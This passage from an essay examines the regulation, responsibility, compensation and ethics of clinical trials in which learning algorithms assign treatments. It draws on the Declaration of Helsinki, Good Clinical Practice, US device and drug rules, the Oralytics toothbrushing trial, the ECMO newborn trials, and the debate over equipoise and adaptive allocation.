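The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as a statement of principles for medical research. It isn't law, but many laws and guidelines build on it. Under paragraph 9 of the latest revision, the *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), responsibility for protecting participants "must always rest with physicians or other researchers" and never with the participants, even though they consented. Paragraph 12 allows only "individuals" with suitable education, training and qualifications to conduct research, under the supervision of a qualified physician or other researcher, so software doesn't qualify.

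The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki allows more people to be held responsible for trial participants. Where the 2013 paragraphs on responsibility named physicians and "other health care professionals", the 2024 version replaces the second group with "researchers", so the statistician who designed a treatment algorithm could be the responsible person. The 2013 version was also addressed mainly to physicians and encouraged others to adopt its principles, whereas the 2024 version states that every individual, team and organisation involved in the research should uphold them. This includes a software company with no doctors on its staff.

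Drug trials also follow a much more detailed guideline called Good Clinical Practice, or ICH E6, which regulators and the drug industry develop through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current version, E6(R3), took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA released it as final guidance that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). It covers trials of medicines, so it would apply to a European repeat of the Parkinson's study but not to Oralytics.

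The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) gives a qualified physician (or, where appropriate, a dentist or another health professional) "overall responsibility" for participants' medical care and for medical decisions made on their behalf. The investigator may delegate tasks "to other persons or parties" but keeps the ultimate responsibility. The investigator must also check that delegates are qualified and know the relevant parts of the protocol, and keep a record of who they are. An outside firm that does some of the work is a "service provider", which the guideline defines as "a person or organisation". A treatment algorithm can't be a delegate, because nobody can brief a program on the protocol or sign an agreement with it.

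The guideline covers software separately, under "computerised systems". The sponsor or investigator who deploys a system must validate it, which means showing that it reliably does what the trial needs. The guideline lists "randomisation, dosing and dose titrations and reductions" among the functions that most need testing, so its drafters evidently expected software to work out doses in some trials.

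These rules can be read together in two ways. On a strict reading, only a health professional may make a medical decision, because the guideline names only "appropriately qualified healthcare professionals" as people who may carry out decisions under the physician. On a looser reading, the physician must answer for each decision but need not make it, and a program that applies the protocol's dosing rule is carrying out a decision people made when they wrote the protocol.

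The looser reading fits the passage on dosing software better. It works well for a fixed rule, such as "halve the dose if the blood count falls below this level". It is harder to apply to a learning algorithm, because the protocol contains the method for producing the rule, and the rule itself changes during the trial. The guideline doesn't settle how far this reading extends to such algorithms. An annex that takes effect in the EU in January 2027 requires the investigator to oversee dose adjustments, but the oversight may range from direct supervision to a review of records, depending on the risk. A later section covers whether a person must approve each decision.

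### US law

The American rules are older and focus more on the individual investigator. Under 21 CFR 312.60, reproduced in FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, a drug investigator is responsible for protecting "the rights, safety, and welfare of subjects under the investigator's care". The investigator signs a form promising to "personally conduct or supervise" the study, as Kleppinger explains in training slides. The FDA enforces this promise, and Tate, writing for a professional body in research ethics, counted four of its letters that cited investigators for failing to supervise personally.

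For devices, eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, the government's online text of 21 CFR 812, defines an investigator as "an individual who actually conducts a clinical investigation", under whose "immediate direction" participants receive or use the device. A sponsor must be a "person", a term that covers only human beings and legal entities. Software is neither, so it can't be an investigator or a sponsor. The FDA expects investigators to delegate, and its guidance on supervision mentions tasks delegated to employees, colleagues and "other third parties", which in context means other people and firms.

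If the algorithm is itself the investigational device, the investigator isn't really delegating to it but testing it, and has a duty to control its use. According to FDA's *Investigators Responsibilities Significant Risk Device Investigations* (1995), the investigator may permit its use only with participants under the investigator's supervision. The meaning of "supervision" was clear enough in 1995, when the device was usually in a clinic. For an insulin doser that acts while the participant sleeps at home, it has to mean something like setting the limits, watching the data and being reachable.

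The law treats the developer differently in drug and device trials. A drug sponsor can transfer duties to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others, and the FDA can then hold that firm directly responsible. McKnight (2021) points out in *Device Clinical Investigations* that the device rules have no such arrangement, so the sponsor answers for its contractors. When a company runs a trial of its own insulin doser, it is both developer and sponsor, and its duties are clear. If a university sponsors the trial and hires a firm to write the software, the firm owes the university whatever the contract states but owes the FDA much less.

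The UK has been more explicit about software, at least for trials of medicines. *Clinical trials for medicines*, the government's guidance on complying with Good Clinical Practice, lists "the development and maintenance of trial specific computerised systems" among the sponsor's functions. A developer who builds a dosing algorithm for a UK drug trial is therefore doing part of the sponsor's job.

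Fewer of these duties apply as the risk falls. For a device without significant risk, 21 CFR 812 sets a shorter list of duties that omits the investigator's duty to supervise use. For a study under the Common Rule alone, the regulations put most duties on the institution and its review board and don't define "sponsor". A trial like Oralytics still has someone in charge, but mainly because its university and review board require it.

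### The responsibility gap

Suppose the paperwork is in order and an investigator's name is on the form. It could still be unfair to blame that person for something a learning algorithm did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the classic argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
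2. What a learning system does depends on what it learns after release, so its makers and operators can't foresee or control its behaviour.
3. So when such a system does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that the usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that decides for itself to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose badly. The commanding officer didn't choose the target, and has less control the more autonomous the weapon is. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible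 for the deaths in it.

The weak point is step 2, which is true of particular actions but much less true of kinds of action. Nobody at Oralytics could have predicted whether the algorithm would send a prompt to a given person on a given evening. But it had only two options at each of 140 decision points, so everybody could see before the trial began that a participant would get between 0 and 140 prompts. People chose those options, the reward (including the penalty for prompting too often), the floor and ceiling on the probabilities, and the start date. Someone who makes these choices can answer for the results without being able to predict each prompt.

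Since the 1940s, ordinary trials have assigned treatments by random-number list, so no clinician decides which drug a participant gets and no one can predict the assignment. When a participant gets the drug that turns out to be worse, nobody calls this a responsibility gap. The investigator answers for having judged that either drug was acceptable for that participant, and the sponsor answers for the design.

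The comparison with randomisation is less reassuring for riskier treatments. A random-number list has fixed odds, but a learning algorithm's odds change during the trial, so the investigator answers for odds she doesn't know in advance. Limits on what the algorithm can do may not limit the harm either. Ten units of insulin can be right after a large meal and very dangerous at three in the morning, so she can learn little about the worst case from a ten-unit maximum. To foresee it, she needs limits that depend on the situation and evidence that the algorithm identifies the situation correctly. If she has neither, the reply to Matthias becomes that she shouldn't have started the trial and can be blamed for doing so.

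Even if a careful team tests everything it reasonably can, the algorithm may harm someone in a way that nobody foresaw. It would then probably be unfair to blame anyone, just as it is when a drug has an unforeseeable side effect. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates culpability from other kinds of responsibility, such as the duty to explain what happened. Matthias's argument is strongest for culpability. The participant is still owed an explanation, medical care and compensation, and it's possible to assign responsibility for all of these before the trial without settling whom to blame.

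### Is the right person on the form?

The opposite worry is that it will be too easy to find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The doctor in a trial of a treatment algorithm is an obvious candidate, because Good Clinical Practice gives a physician overall responsibility for medical decisions, and that physician may never have seen the algorithm's reward function.

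Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to test for this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can have meaningful control over a system without approving its every action, provided that it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
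- **Tracing.** It's possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

Oralytics does fairly well on tracking, though its inputs don't capture some good reasons not to send a prompt, such as a sore mouth. That hardly matters for toothbrushing, but by the same test, a dosing algorithm that couldn't detect an infection or a missed meal would have a serious defect.

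Tracing requires someone who both understands the algorithm and feels responsible for the patients. A trial with good paperwork can still fail this condition, because the engineers may have only the understanding and the doctor only the sense of responsibility. To meet it, the investigator needs to learn enough to explain the worst the algorithm could do to a participant, and someone from the algorithm team should have a written duty to the participants as well as to the project. A weakness of the account is that it doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. A demanding standard would disqualify many investigators in ordinary drug trials, who couldn't explain the chemistry either.

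These conditions are easier to meet in a trial than in ordinary care or on a battlefield. Before the first participant enrols, a protocol has recorded the purpose and the limits, a review board has examined the plan, and a named investigator has agreed to be responsible. When a hospital buys a product, the vendor, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the others, and there may be no document that settles who is responsible. "We couldn't have known" is also a poor defence for people who ran a study because they didn't know and asked others to bear the uncertainty.

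Some evidence suggests that specialists see the problem as an old one made worse. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026) comments on a study in which Nichol and colleagues questioned a panel of experts over several rounds about trials of AI that works without a clinician. The panellists did not agree that autonomy creates wholly new ethical problems. The panel was small, entirely American and concerned with screening for eye disease, so it is weak evidence about treatment. Sullivan's own advice applies well to treatment trials. It says that the trial's documents should identify who can override or suspend the system, and assign accountability in advance. Liu and Liu similarly propose an "automation scope of practice" that records what a system may do and under which conditions, like the list of procedures that a hospital permits a nurse or surgeon to perform.

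### A blank schedule

One day during the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled in their apps. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe the cause in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*. Every morning the algorithm made each participant a schedule for the next 70 days, as a fallback if the connection failed. A central server, maintained by a different team, collected the schedules and sent them to the phones. That day the server didn't wait long enough for all of them, and it sent blank schedules to some participants. The teams fixed the fault on the next business day, and the algorithm's developers recorded which people and decision points it had affected.

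This is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it's hard to hold any one of them responsible. It isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the algorithm had worked correctly. Who is responsible matters little in the toothbrushing trial, where some people missed a day or so of messages. It would matter more if the same fault hit an imagined European trial of the Parkinson's app, in which patients take levodopa when the app prompts them. A university team supplies the algorithm, a software firm runs the server, a hospital is the sponsor and a neurologist is the investigator. One morning the schedules arrive blank, and several patients miss a dose and can hardly move until noon.

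The software firm set the waiting time, so it made the most direct mistake. As a service provider under Good Clinical Practice, it must run its own quality controls and tell the sponsor about incidents that might affect safety. But the university team knew how long its calculations took and that this time would grow as more patients joined. If neither contract mentions the waiting time, each team can honestly say that the other should have raised it. Trella and colleagues recommend that software teams agree before launch who will document which faults. The agreement should also cover how long each system waits for the others and what it sends if nothing arrives.

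The gap between the two contracts doesn't relieve the sponsor of responsibility. Under the guideline, the sponsor keeps any of its tasks that an agreement doesn't specifically transfer, and remains ultimately responsible for those that it does. The sponsor also has to keep a record of each important system, its interfaces and who manages it. "Interfaces between systems should also be defined and validated", and this fault was in an interface. A single test with a slow reply would probably have exposed it. So the hospital, as sponsor, answers for the missed doses even if both suppliers did everything their contracts required, though it may be able to recover the cost from them.

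The neurologist is responsible for what reaches the patient, not for checking waiting times on a server. She should have told patients to go back to their usual times if the app showed nothing, and she must make sure that anyone who became ill gets care and that the study records the missed doses as protocol deviations. How soon she can act depends on what she can see, and the guideline requires the sponsor to give investigators timely access to the data they need for treatment decisions. The failure was mostly the hospital's if she couldn't see the schedules and learned of the fault a day later from a patient's daughter, but partly hers if she had a dashboard and didn't look at it.

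Before approving the study, the review board should have asked what a patient receives when the software fails, a question that takes no technical knowledge. If it asked and got a sensible answer, it isn't to blame for a fault in the implementation. It should now hear about the incident, because missed doses are new information about safety, and it can require changes or suspend its approval. If the board never asked, it shares some responsibility, but its members are unlikely to owe the patients money.

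### Compensation for injury

Paragraph 15 of the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to ensure "appropriate compensation and treatment" for people harmed by taking part. It doesn't mention fault, so it covers the case Matthias's argument leaves unresolved, in which a participant is harmed even though everyone was careful.

US federal rules don't require anyone to compensate injured participants. For research above minimal risk, the consent form must state whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but neither has to be. EU law requires member states to have compensation systems for trials of medicines and devices, usually through insurance. The UK requires insurance or indemnity for the legal liability of sponsors and investigators in medicines trials. That liability generally depends on negligence, although drug companies commonly promise to pay without proof of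 fault. Good Clinical Practice mostly defers to local law, but it forbids consent forms that appear to release the investigator, the sponsor or their service providers from liability for negligence. This protects a participant's claim against an outside developer of the algorithm.

Even where someone would have to pay for an injury, a participant may be unable to prove that the algorithm caused it. In an invented example, the chance of a dangerous fall in blood sugar on an ordinary night is 1 in 1,000, and a larger dose that the algorithm tries raises it to 1.5 in 1,000. Over a million nights on the larger dose, there would be about 1,500 dangerous falls instead of 1,000, so the larger dose would have caused about one in three. A civil court usually asks whether the dose was more likely than not the cause. If these figures were the only evidence, none of the 1,500 people could prove that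 it was, and none would be compensated, although the algorithm injured about 500 of them. On such evidence alone, a claim would succeed only if the dose more than doubled the risk.

This is a strong reason for sponsors to promise compensation without proof of fault, and to presume causation for a list of injuries agreed before the trial. An insulin trial might cover every severe episode of low blood sugar on a night when the algorithm was in control. The sponsor would also pay for some injuries that would have happened anyway. In the example, it would make three payments for every one it strictly owes, which could be too expensive for a small university trial. Paying everyone one-third of their loss would cost the sponsor the right total, but it would leave the 500 people whom the algorithm injured with too little.

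The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon help some claimants. It covers software, doesn't require proof of negligence, and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A company's trial might count as putting the algorithm into service, but a university's non-commercial trial almost certainly doesn't.

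### Access after the trial

Paragraph 34 of the Declaration requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants who still need an intervention afterwards to keep getting it if the trial shows that it is beneficial and reasonably safe. The researchers, health systems or governments may provide it. A review board can approve exceptions, and the consent process must tell participants what will happen after the trial. No general federal rule in the US makes this a legal duty.

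Continued access is less straightforward for a treatment algorithm than for a drug. The algorithm needs a server, a supply of data and someone to watch it, and if those disappear the participant has an app that does nothing. People with the Argus II, an implant that restored some vision, were in a worse position when its maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting the device while it was still in their eyes.

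Participants in a learning trial seem to have an additional claim to the final policy, because their data helped produce it. The claim is strongest for those who joined early. In Oralytics, the first participants probably spent about half of their 70 days on the algorithm's starting guess. Weekly updates then gave them improved versions, but they finished months before the final one existed. Giving them the final policy would let them benefit from improvements that began with their data.

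On the other hand, one person's data is a small part of what a pooled policy learns from, and people who give data to an ordinary drug trial don't gain a right to the drug by doing so. The Declaration calls for continued access only if the participant needs the intervention and it works. Many trials of treatment algorithms are too small or too short to show that the policy works, and nobody owes participants continued access to a policy that may be useless.

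If a policy passes that test, the sponsor has to decide which version to provide. Letting it go on learning would continue the experiment after the trial's oversight had ended. A frozen version is safer, but the sponsor should remove the exploration, which gives each treatment a minimum chance of being chosen, because it was there to benefit the research. A frozen policy can go out of date as people's habits or the sensors change, so someone has to check it and have the authority to switch it off. The investigator would do that during the trial. Afterwards the participant's own doctor or the company supplying the product has to do it, and the sponsor should get their agreement before the first participant enrols. If the software is an unapproved medical device, the sponsor will usually need the regulator's permission as well, for example through an extension of the study.

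## May an algorithm experiment on participants in order to learn?

Unlike a fixed policy, an algorithm that is still learning has to explore, which means sometimes choosing the option that currently looks worse. Suppose an algorithm sent prompts only where they had worked so far. If its first few prompts happened to reach people on hectic mornings, it would rate prompts as useless, stop sending them, and never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

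So some participants sometimes get a treatment that the trial's own data suggest is worse. Whether a researcher may do that to a patient is an old question in the ethics of randomised trials, and people worked out the main answers for drugs and surgery long before trials used learning algorithms.

### Theoretical and clinical equipoise

In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the legal scholar Charles Fried held that a doctor may assign a patient's treatment at random only if the doctor has no preference between the options, a state now called theoretical equipoise. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman pointed out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that hardly any trial could be completed under this rule. A hunch or the first few results would be enough to give a doctor a preference, so a conscientious investigator would have to stop long before the trial reached a conclusion.

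Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when the expert community honestly disagrees about which treatment is better. An investigator who favours drug A may still randomise patients between A and B if she accepts that competent colleagues would prescribe B. Freedman added that the trial must have a realistic chance of settling the disagreement. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (2019) derives from this principle that no patient should receive less than competent care and that joining the trial should not systematically disadvantage anyone.

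Some bioethicists reject clinical equipoise altogether. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003) that it wrongly treats research as a form of medical care. Researchers already do things to participants that no doctor would do for a patient's own good, such as taking extra blood samples, and this is generally accepted if the risk is small, the knowledge is worth having and the participant has agreed. On this view, giving someone a treatment that is probably slightly worse is another research burden, acceptable under the same conditions.

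These positions matter more when an algorithm chooses treatments than in an ordinary trial, where the investigators usually don't see the results until the end and so can remain uncertain by not looking. A learning algorithm uses the results as they come in.

### Twelve newborns in Michigan

The best-known attempt to learn while protecting participants is a trial of newborn babies whose lungs were failing. Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan had already treated dozens of such babies with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They expected ECMO to beat conventional treatment with a ventilator and drugs, and did not want to give half the babies a treatment they thought inferior.

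In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues used a rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, someone draws a ball at random, gives the baby that treatment and puts the ball back. They then add another ball, for the same treatment if the baby survives or for the other treatment if the baby dies.

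The first baby got ECMO and survived, so the urn held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second baby got conventional treatment, which had a one-in-three chance of being drawn, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. Every later baby got ECMO and survived, and by the tenth the chance of drawing ECMO was 10 in 11. When the trial ended, eleven babies had received ECMO and one had received conventional treatment.

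Most readers could see that the design had worked as intended for the babies in the trial, but many doctors didn't believe the result, because the comparison group had only one baby. If one of the twelve babies was bound to die whatever the treatment, the simplest way of counting gives a non-negligible 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional treatment.

*Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and Conventional Medical Therapy in Neonates with Persistent Pulmonary Hypertension of the Newborn* (O'Rourke, Crone and colleagues, 1989) reports a later trial in Boston, which randomised babies equally until one treatment had four deaths, then gave every later baby the other. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and one of the 29 on ECMO. Many doctors were still unsure. *UK Collaborative Randomised Trial of Neonatal Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* (UK Collaborative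 ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports a trial that randomised 185 babies equally. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died, against 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. The organisers stopped the trial early because ECMO's advantage was so clear.

The two later trials put 102 more babies on conventional treatment, and 58 of them died. It would be unfair to blame the urn for those deaths, because twelve babies were too few to convince people under any design, and the British doctors also wanted to know about disability among survivors. But when a trial spares its own participants in a way that produces very little evidence, other patients may be harmed instead.

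### Should the odds follow the results?

Play-the-winner is an early form of response-adaptive allocation, which shifts the odds of getting each treatment towards the arm that is doing better. The idea predates play-the-winner. William Thompson, who in 1933 devised the rule now known as Thompson sampling, worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment, as the statistician Donald Berry recalls in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025). So the rule that Oralytics uses to time its toothbrushing prompts was first devised to address the ethical problem this section discusses.

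Berry also endorses the argument that shifting odds bring research closer to what patients hope for, a better chance of getting the better treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives the duty to protect participants as one reason for the method's growing appeal.

Hey and Kimmelman (2015), in *Are outcome-adaptive allocation trials ethical?*, replied that the ethical advantage mostly disappears on inspection, at least in trials with two arms and in early-stage research. Equal allocation is normally the most efficient design, so a trial that departs from it tends to need more people to answer the same question. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, set out the objections at greater length:

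- **Some people still get the worse treatment.** If the data are good enough to make B less likely, why give B to anyone? Shifting the odds is a half-measure. To defend it by saying that most participants get the better treatment is to trade some people's welfare for others', which the method was supposed to avoid.
- **Early and late participants fare differently.** Those who join early get little or no benefit from the shift, because there are few data to shift the odds with. Those who join late and draw the short straw get a treatment that the data by then strongly disfavour.
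- **The method may mislead participants.** People in trials often think that staff chose their treatment to suit them personally. If they hear that the odds favour whatever is working, this mistake becomes easier to make.
- **The method can backfire.** The early data may favour the wrong arm. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, found in simulations that this was a serious risk, with many more patients sometimes ending up on the inferior treatment.

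Sim also argues that an adaptive trial may put a larger number of people on the worse treatment, even if the proportion is smaller, because it needs more participants. But unequal odds alone reduce the number, provided they favor the better treatment from the start. For two arms with equally variable outcomes, the information a trial yields per participant is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of participants in one arm. That is 0.25 for a 50:50 split and 0.21 for a 70:30 split, so a trial that needed 200 people at 50:50 would need about 238 at 70:30, and would put 71 of them on the worse treatment instead of 100. Sim's worry holds if the odds fluctuate, or if correcting for changes in who joined over time requires many extra patients. Both are real problems in adaptive trials.

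The strongest reply to the first objection, about giving B to anyone at all, comes from the philosopher Alex John London. If a doctor who believes in B may give it to a patient with certainty, a trial may give it with some lower probability. *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), which London co-wrote, uses this argument against the statistician Colin Begg, who had called response-adaptive allocation "explicitly unethical". It gives the example of a treatment that 40% of experts favour. Nobody would think it wrong for those experts to prescribe it, so equipoise can't require an even split of opinion or 50:50 odds of assignment.

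This seems right, but it doesn't establish a duty to shift the odds. If any odds are acceptable as long as experts disagree, then equal odds are acceptable too. London also suggests that the odds should mirror the share of fully informed experts who would favour each treatment at that moment. That is a reasonable ideal, but nobody has a good way to measure that share during a trial.

People who join early are no worse off than they would have been in a trial with fixed odds, so the objection about timing is weaker than it looks. It is stronger when the sickest patients can't safely wait, such as a newborn who can't breathe.

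For an ordinary comparison of two drugs, then, equal allocation with a clear rule for stopping early is usually the safer choice. Review board members disagree about whether unequal allocation is ethical. *Heterogeneous perception of the ethical legitimacy of unbalanced randomization* reports a survey of 148 members, who rated from 0 to 10 whether unequal randomisation respects equipoise. Their answers varied widely and averaged 4.5. Whatever the justification, 58 were sceptical of unequal odds and 46 accepted them. The survey concerned fixed odds, so opinion may well be even more divided on odds that change during a trial.

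### From one choice to 140

A treatment algorithm chooses repeatedly for the same person, so it isn't obvious what experts are supposed to be uncertain about. The test should be whether a reasonable minority of experts would be content for the person to get each possible treatment in each situation that can arise. Testing only the policy as a whole is too lenient. Experts may well disagree about whether a learning system that sends prompts is better than no system, but an algorithm that was good on average could still include choices that no competent clinician would defend.

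Oralytics easily passes this test, since no dentist has a firm professional view on whether a given patient needs a message tonight. An estimate by the algorithm that a prompt has a 2% chance of helping doesn't affect this, because it wouldn't persuade a sensible expert to change their mind, let alone a community of experts. The estimate comes from a simple model with four inputs, and the analysis after the trial found that one convincing-looking pattern in such estimates was consistent with chance.

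Under theoretical equipoise, the answer is the opposite. The Oralytics starting guess favoured prompts for people who had opened the app the day before, so by that standard the trial was out of balance before it began. No learning algorithm could meet that standard, because such algorithms are designed to form preferences and act on them.

Repeated choices also change who loses and who gains from exploration. In a drug trial with one assignment per person, those who get the worse treatment lose and other people gain. In a repeated trial, something learned about a participant on day 5 can improve that participant's treatment on day 50. This answers some of Sim's complaint about trading one person's welfare for another's, but only if the algorithm learns about individuals and has enough time left to use what it learned. Exploration on the last evening of the trial can't help the participant,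 so an algorithm designed only to benefit its current participant would explore a lot at the start and not at all at the end.

The Oralytics algorithm did neither of these things. It pooled everyone's data, so each person supplied little more than 1% of the data it learned from, and its minimum rate of exploration was the same on day 70 as on day 1. Most of the exploration therefore has to be justified as it would be in any trial, by the knowledge it produces, and the burden on participants has to be small enough to be worth it. Miller and Brody's way of thinking fits this case well, since a useless message about toothbrushing is a smaller burden than a blood sample.

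When an algorithm makes repeated choices for the same participant, exploration at one decision can also cause harm at later ones, because people tire of prompts. The burden therefore has to be judged over the whole sequence.

### What a floor buys and what it costs

Thompson sampling explores on its own as long as its estimates are uncertain. Most teams still set a minimum and maximum probability of treatment. The Oralytics design paper by Trella and colleagues sets them at 0.2 and 0.8, and the team's earlier simulations used 0.1 and 0.9.

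The limits serve the later analysis, in which statisticians compare occasions when someone got a prompt with similar occasions when someone didn't. Without a floor, there might be almost nothing to compare. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) proves that, for a wide range of learning algorithms, keeping every probability within suitable limits guarantees a trial a certain level of power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. The guarantee depends on the designers' guess about the size of the effect, though, and if they guess too high, the limits will allow too little exploration.

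The cost to the participant is easy to work out in an invented case. Suppose that prompts are useless for one person throughout the trial, and that an algorithm without limits would have sent them with a probability of 0.02. (Oralytics built its limits into the formula for the probability, so there is no unrestricted figure to look up.) Over 140 decisions:

- without a floor, 140 × 0.02 ≈ 3 prompts;
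- with a floor of 0.2, 140 × 0.2 = 28 prompts.

Because of the floor, this person has received about 25 extra unhelpful prompts in ten weeks, or two or three a week. If prompts always helped someone, and the algorithm would otherwise have sent them with a probability of 0.98, the ceiling of 0.8 would withhold about 25 of them over the same period.

What the trial gets in return depends on how noisy the data are. In the nine-person pilot, the variance of brushing scores that the model couldn't explain was 3,878, which means that a person's score typically missed the prediction by about 62 seconds. If σ² is that variance, n the number of decisions and π the probability of a prompt, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

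√(σ² / (n·π·(1 − π)))

The table applies this formula to all 72 analysed participants, with 10,080 decisions between them. The figures are rough because they assume that the probability stays at the floor throughout and that the decisions are independent.

| Floor | Prompts to a person they don't help, over 140 decisions | Smallest effect the trial would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 70 | 3.5 seconds per prompt |
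| 0.2 | 28 | 4.3 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14 | 5.8 seconds |
| 0.02 | 3 | 12.4 seconds |

("Probably" means an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level.)

A floor of 0.02 would have made the trial close to pointless unless prompts had a large effect. With a coin toss, the researchers would have learned only slightly more than with the floor of 0.2, and our unlucky participant would have received 42 more useless messages. The floor of 0.2 does mean 25 more prompts than an ideal algorithm would send. But a learning algorithm with a floor is still gentler on participants than the standard trial, which randomises every decision equally.

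The simulations in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) model people who get tired of a treatment and recover when it stops. Choosing treatments at random throughout gave the most statistical power and the worst outcomes. Limiting the treatment probabilities raised power a good deal and made outcomes moderately worse.

Choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 is a judgement, and both look defensible for toothbrushing. The Oralytics team based its limits on earlier data and scientific judgement. Every version of the algorithm in their final simulations used 0.2 and 0.8, so those simulations couldn't show how participants would have fared under other limits. A table like the one above takes an afternoon to produce, and a review board could reasonably ask for one. Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, argues that equipoise gives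 researchers reason to get the most information for the least burden on each patient. For a learning algorithm, that means a floor no higher than the scientific question needs, but not so low that participants bear the burden of exploration without helping to answer that question.

### If the prompt were a drug

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the algorithm chooses between two doses of a drug, and that in a certain situation one of them has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously harming the patient each time it is given. If the algorithm would choose that dose 2% of the time, the chance of serious harm over 140 decisions is about 3%. With a floor of 0.2, it is about 24%. The same floor that made a toothbrusher miss 25 messages now exposes the patient to the danger repeatedly, however strong the algorithm's evidence is that the dose is bad.

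Drugs also differ from prompts in that experts have views about how to use them. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, has a narrow range between too little and too much, and *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Klein, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) notes that dosing remains difficult after almost 70 years of use. When a patient's blood is already too thin, no competent doctor would raise the dose. When the blood test is in the middle of the target range, some would leave the dose alone and others might adjust it slightly.

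The equipoise test for each option in each situation determines which doses an algorithm may explore. It may explore among the doses that a reasonable minority of experts would prescribe for this patient in this state, and the probability floor may apply to those. Any other dose should have a probability of exactly zero. The trial will then yield no information about the excluded doses in that state, but that loss is worth accepting. The protocol has to specify which doses are acceptable in which states. A later section on protections against error covers the action limits that enforce this.

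The Parkinson's trial in Jerusalem roughly followed this rule. It picked dose times at random, but only within windows that each patient's doctor had agreed to. Its algorithm didn't learn, but the same method would suit one that did.

Even within the acceptable range, exploration with a drug needs more caution than exploration with a message. The effects of a warfarin dose last for days, so Monday's dose is still acting when the algorithm chooses again on Tuesday, and two doses that are each acceptable may be harmful in sequence. Withholding a dose isn't a safe default either, because it harms someone who depends on the drug. As evidence builds up that one of the acceptable doses is worse, experts would eventually no longer disagree about it. A prompting algorithm can continue past that point without much harm, but with a drug, someone has to watch for it. The safety monitoring board is the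 natural choice, since the algorithm's own confidence is a poor guide.

Researchers can also do some of the exploration before they involve any patients. Since 2008, the FDA has accepted tests of insulin controllers on a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests. An algorithm that has made its worst mistakes on simulated patients needs to explore less on real ones, but only to the extent that the model resembles real patients.

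### Who learns from whom

With pooling, the algorithm uses what it learned from earlier participants to help choose treatment for later ones. In Oralytics, it chose the earlier participants' treatment from its starting guess for weeks. Sim's objection about early and late participants therefore applies here too. One defence, which Sim attributes to Christopher Palmer, is that medicine always treats tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim answers that nobody decides when a person falls ill, but an investigator decides how a trial works and must justify the differences it creates.

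The design is easy to justify for Oralytics because every participant got the best policy available at the time, keeping later participants on the initial policy would have helped nobody, and the order in which people joined had little to do with how much they needed help. If a drug trial enrolled its most severely ill patients first, the same design would leave them to bear the risks of the untrained policy. A team can avoid this by starting from better data or by spreading severe cases across the recruitment period, if their condition allows it.

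A harder problem to fix is that a shared policy may suit the majority and fail a minority. If prompts add 3 seconds of brushing for 60 people and take away 6 seconds for the other 12, perhaps because the messages irritate them, the average effect is (60 × 3 − 12 × 6) ÷ 72 = +1.5 seconds. Unless one of the algorithm's inputs separates the two groups, it will learn that prompts work and send more of them to everybody, and more data will only reinforce this.

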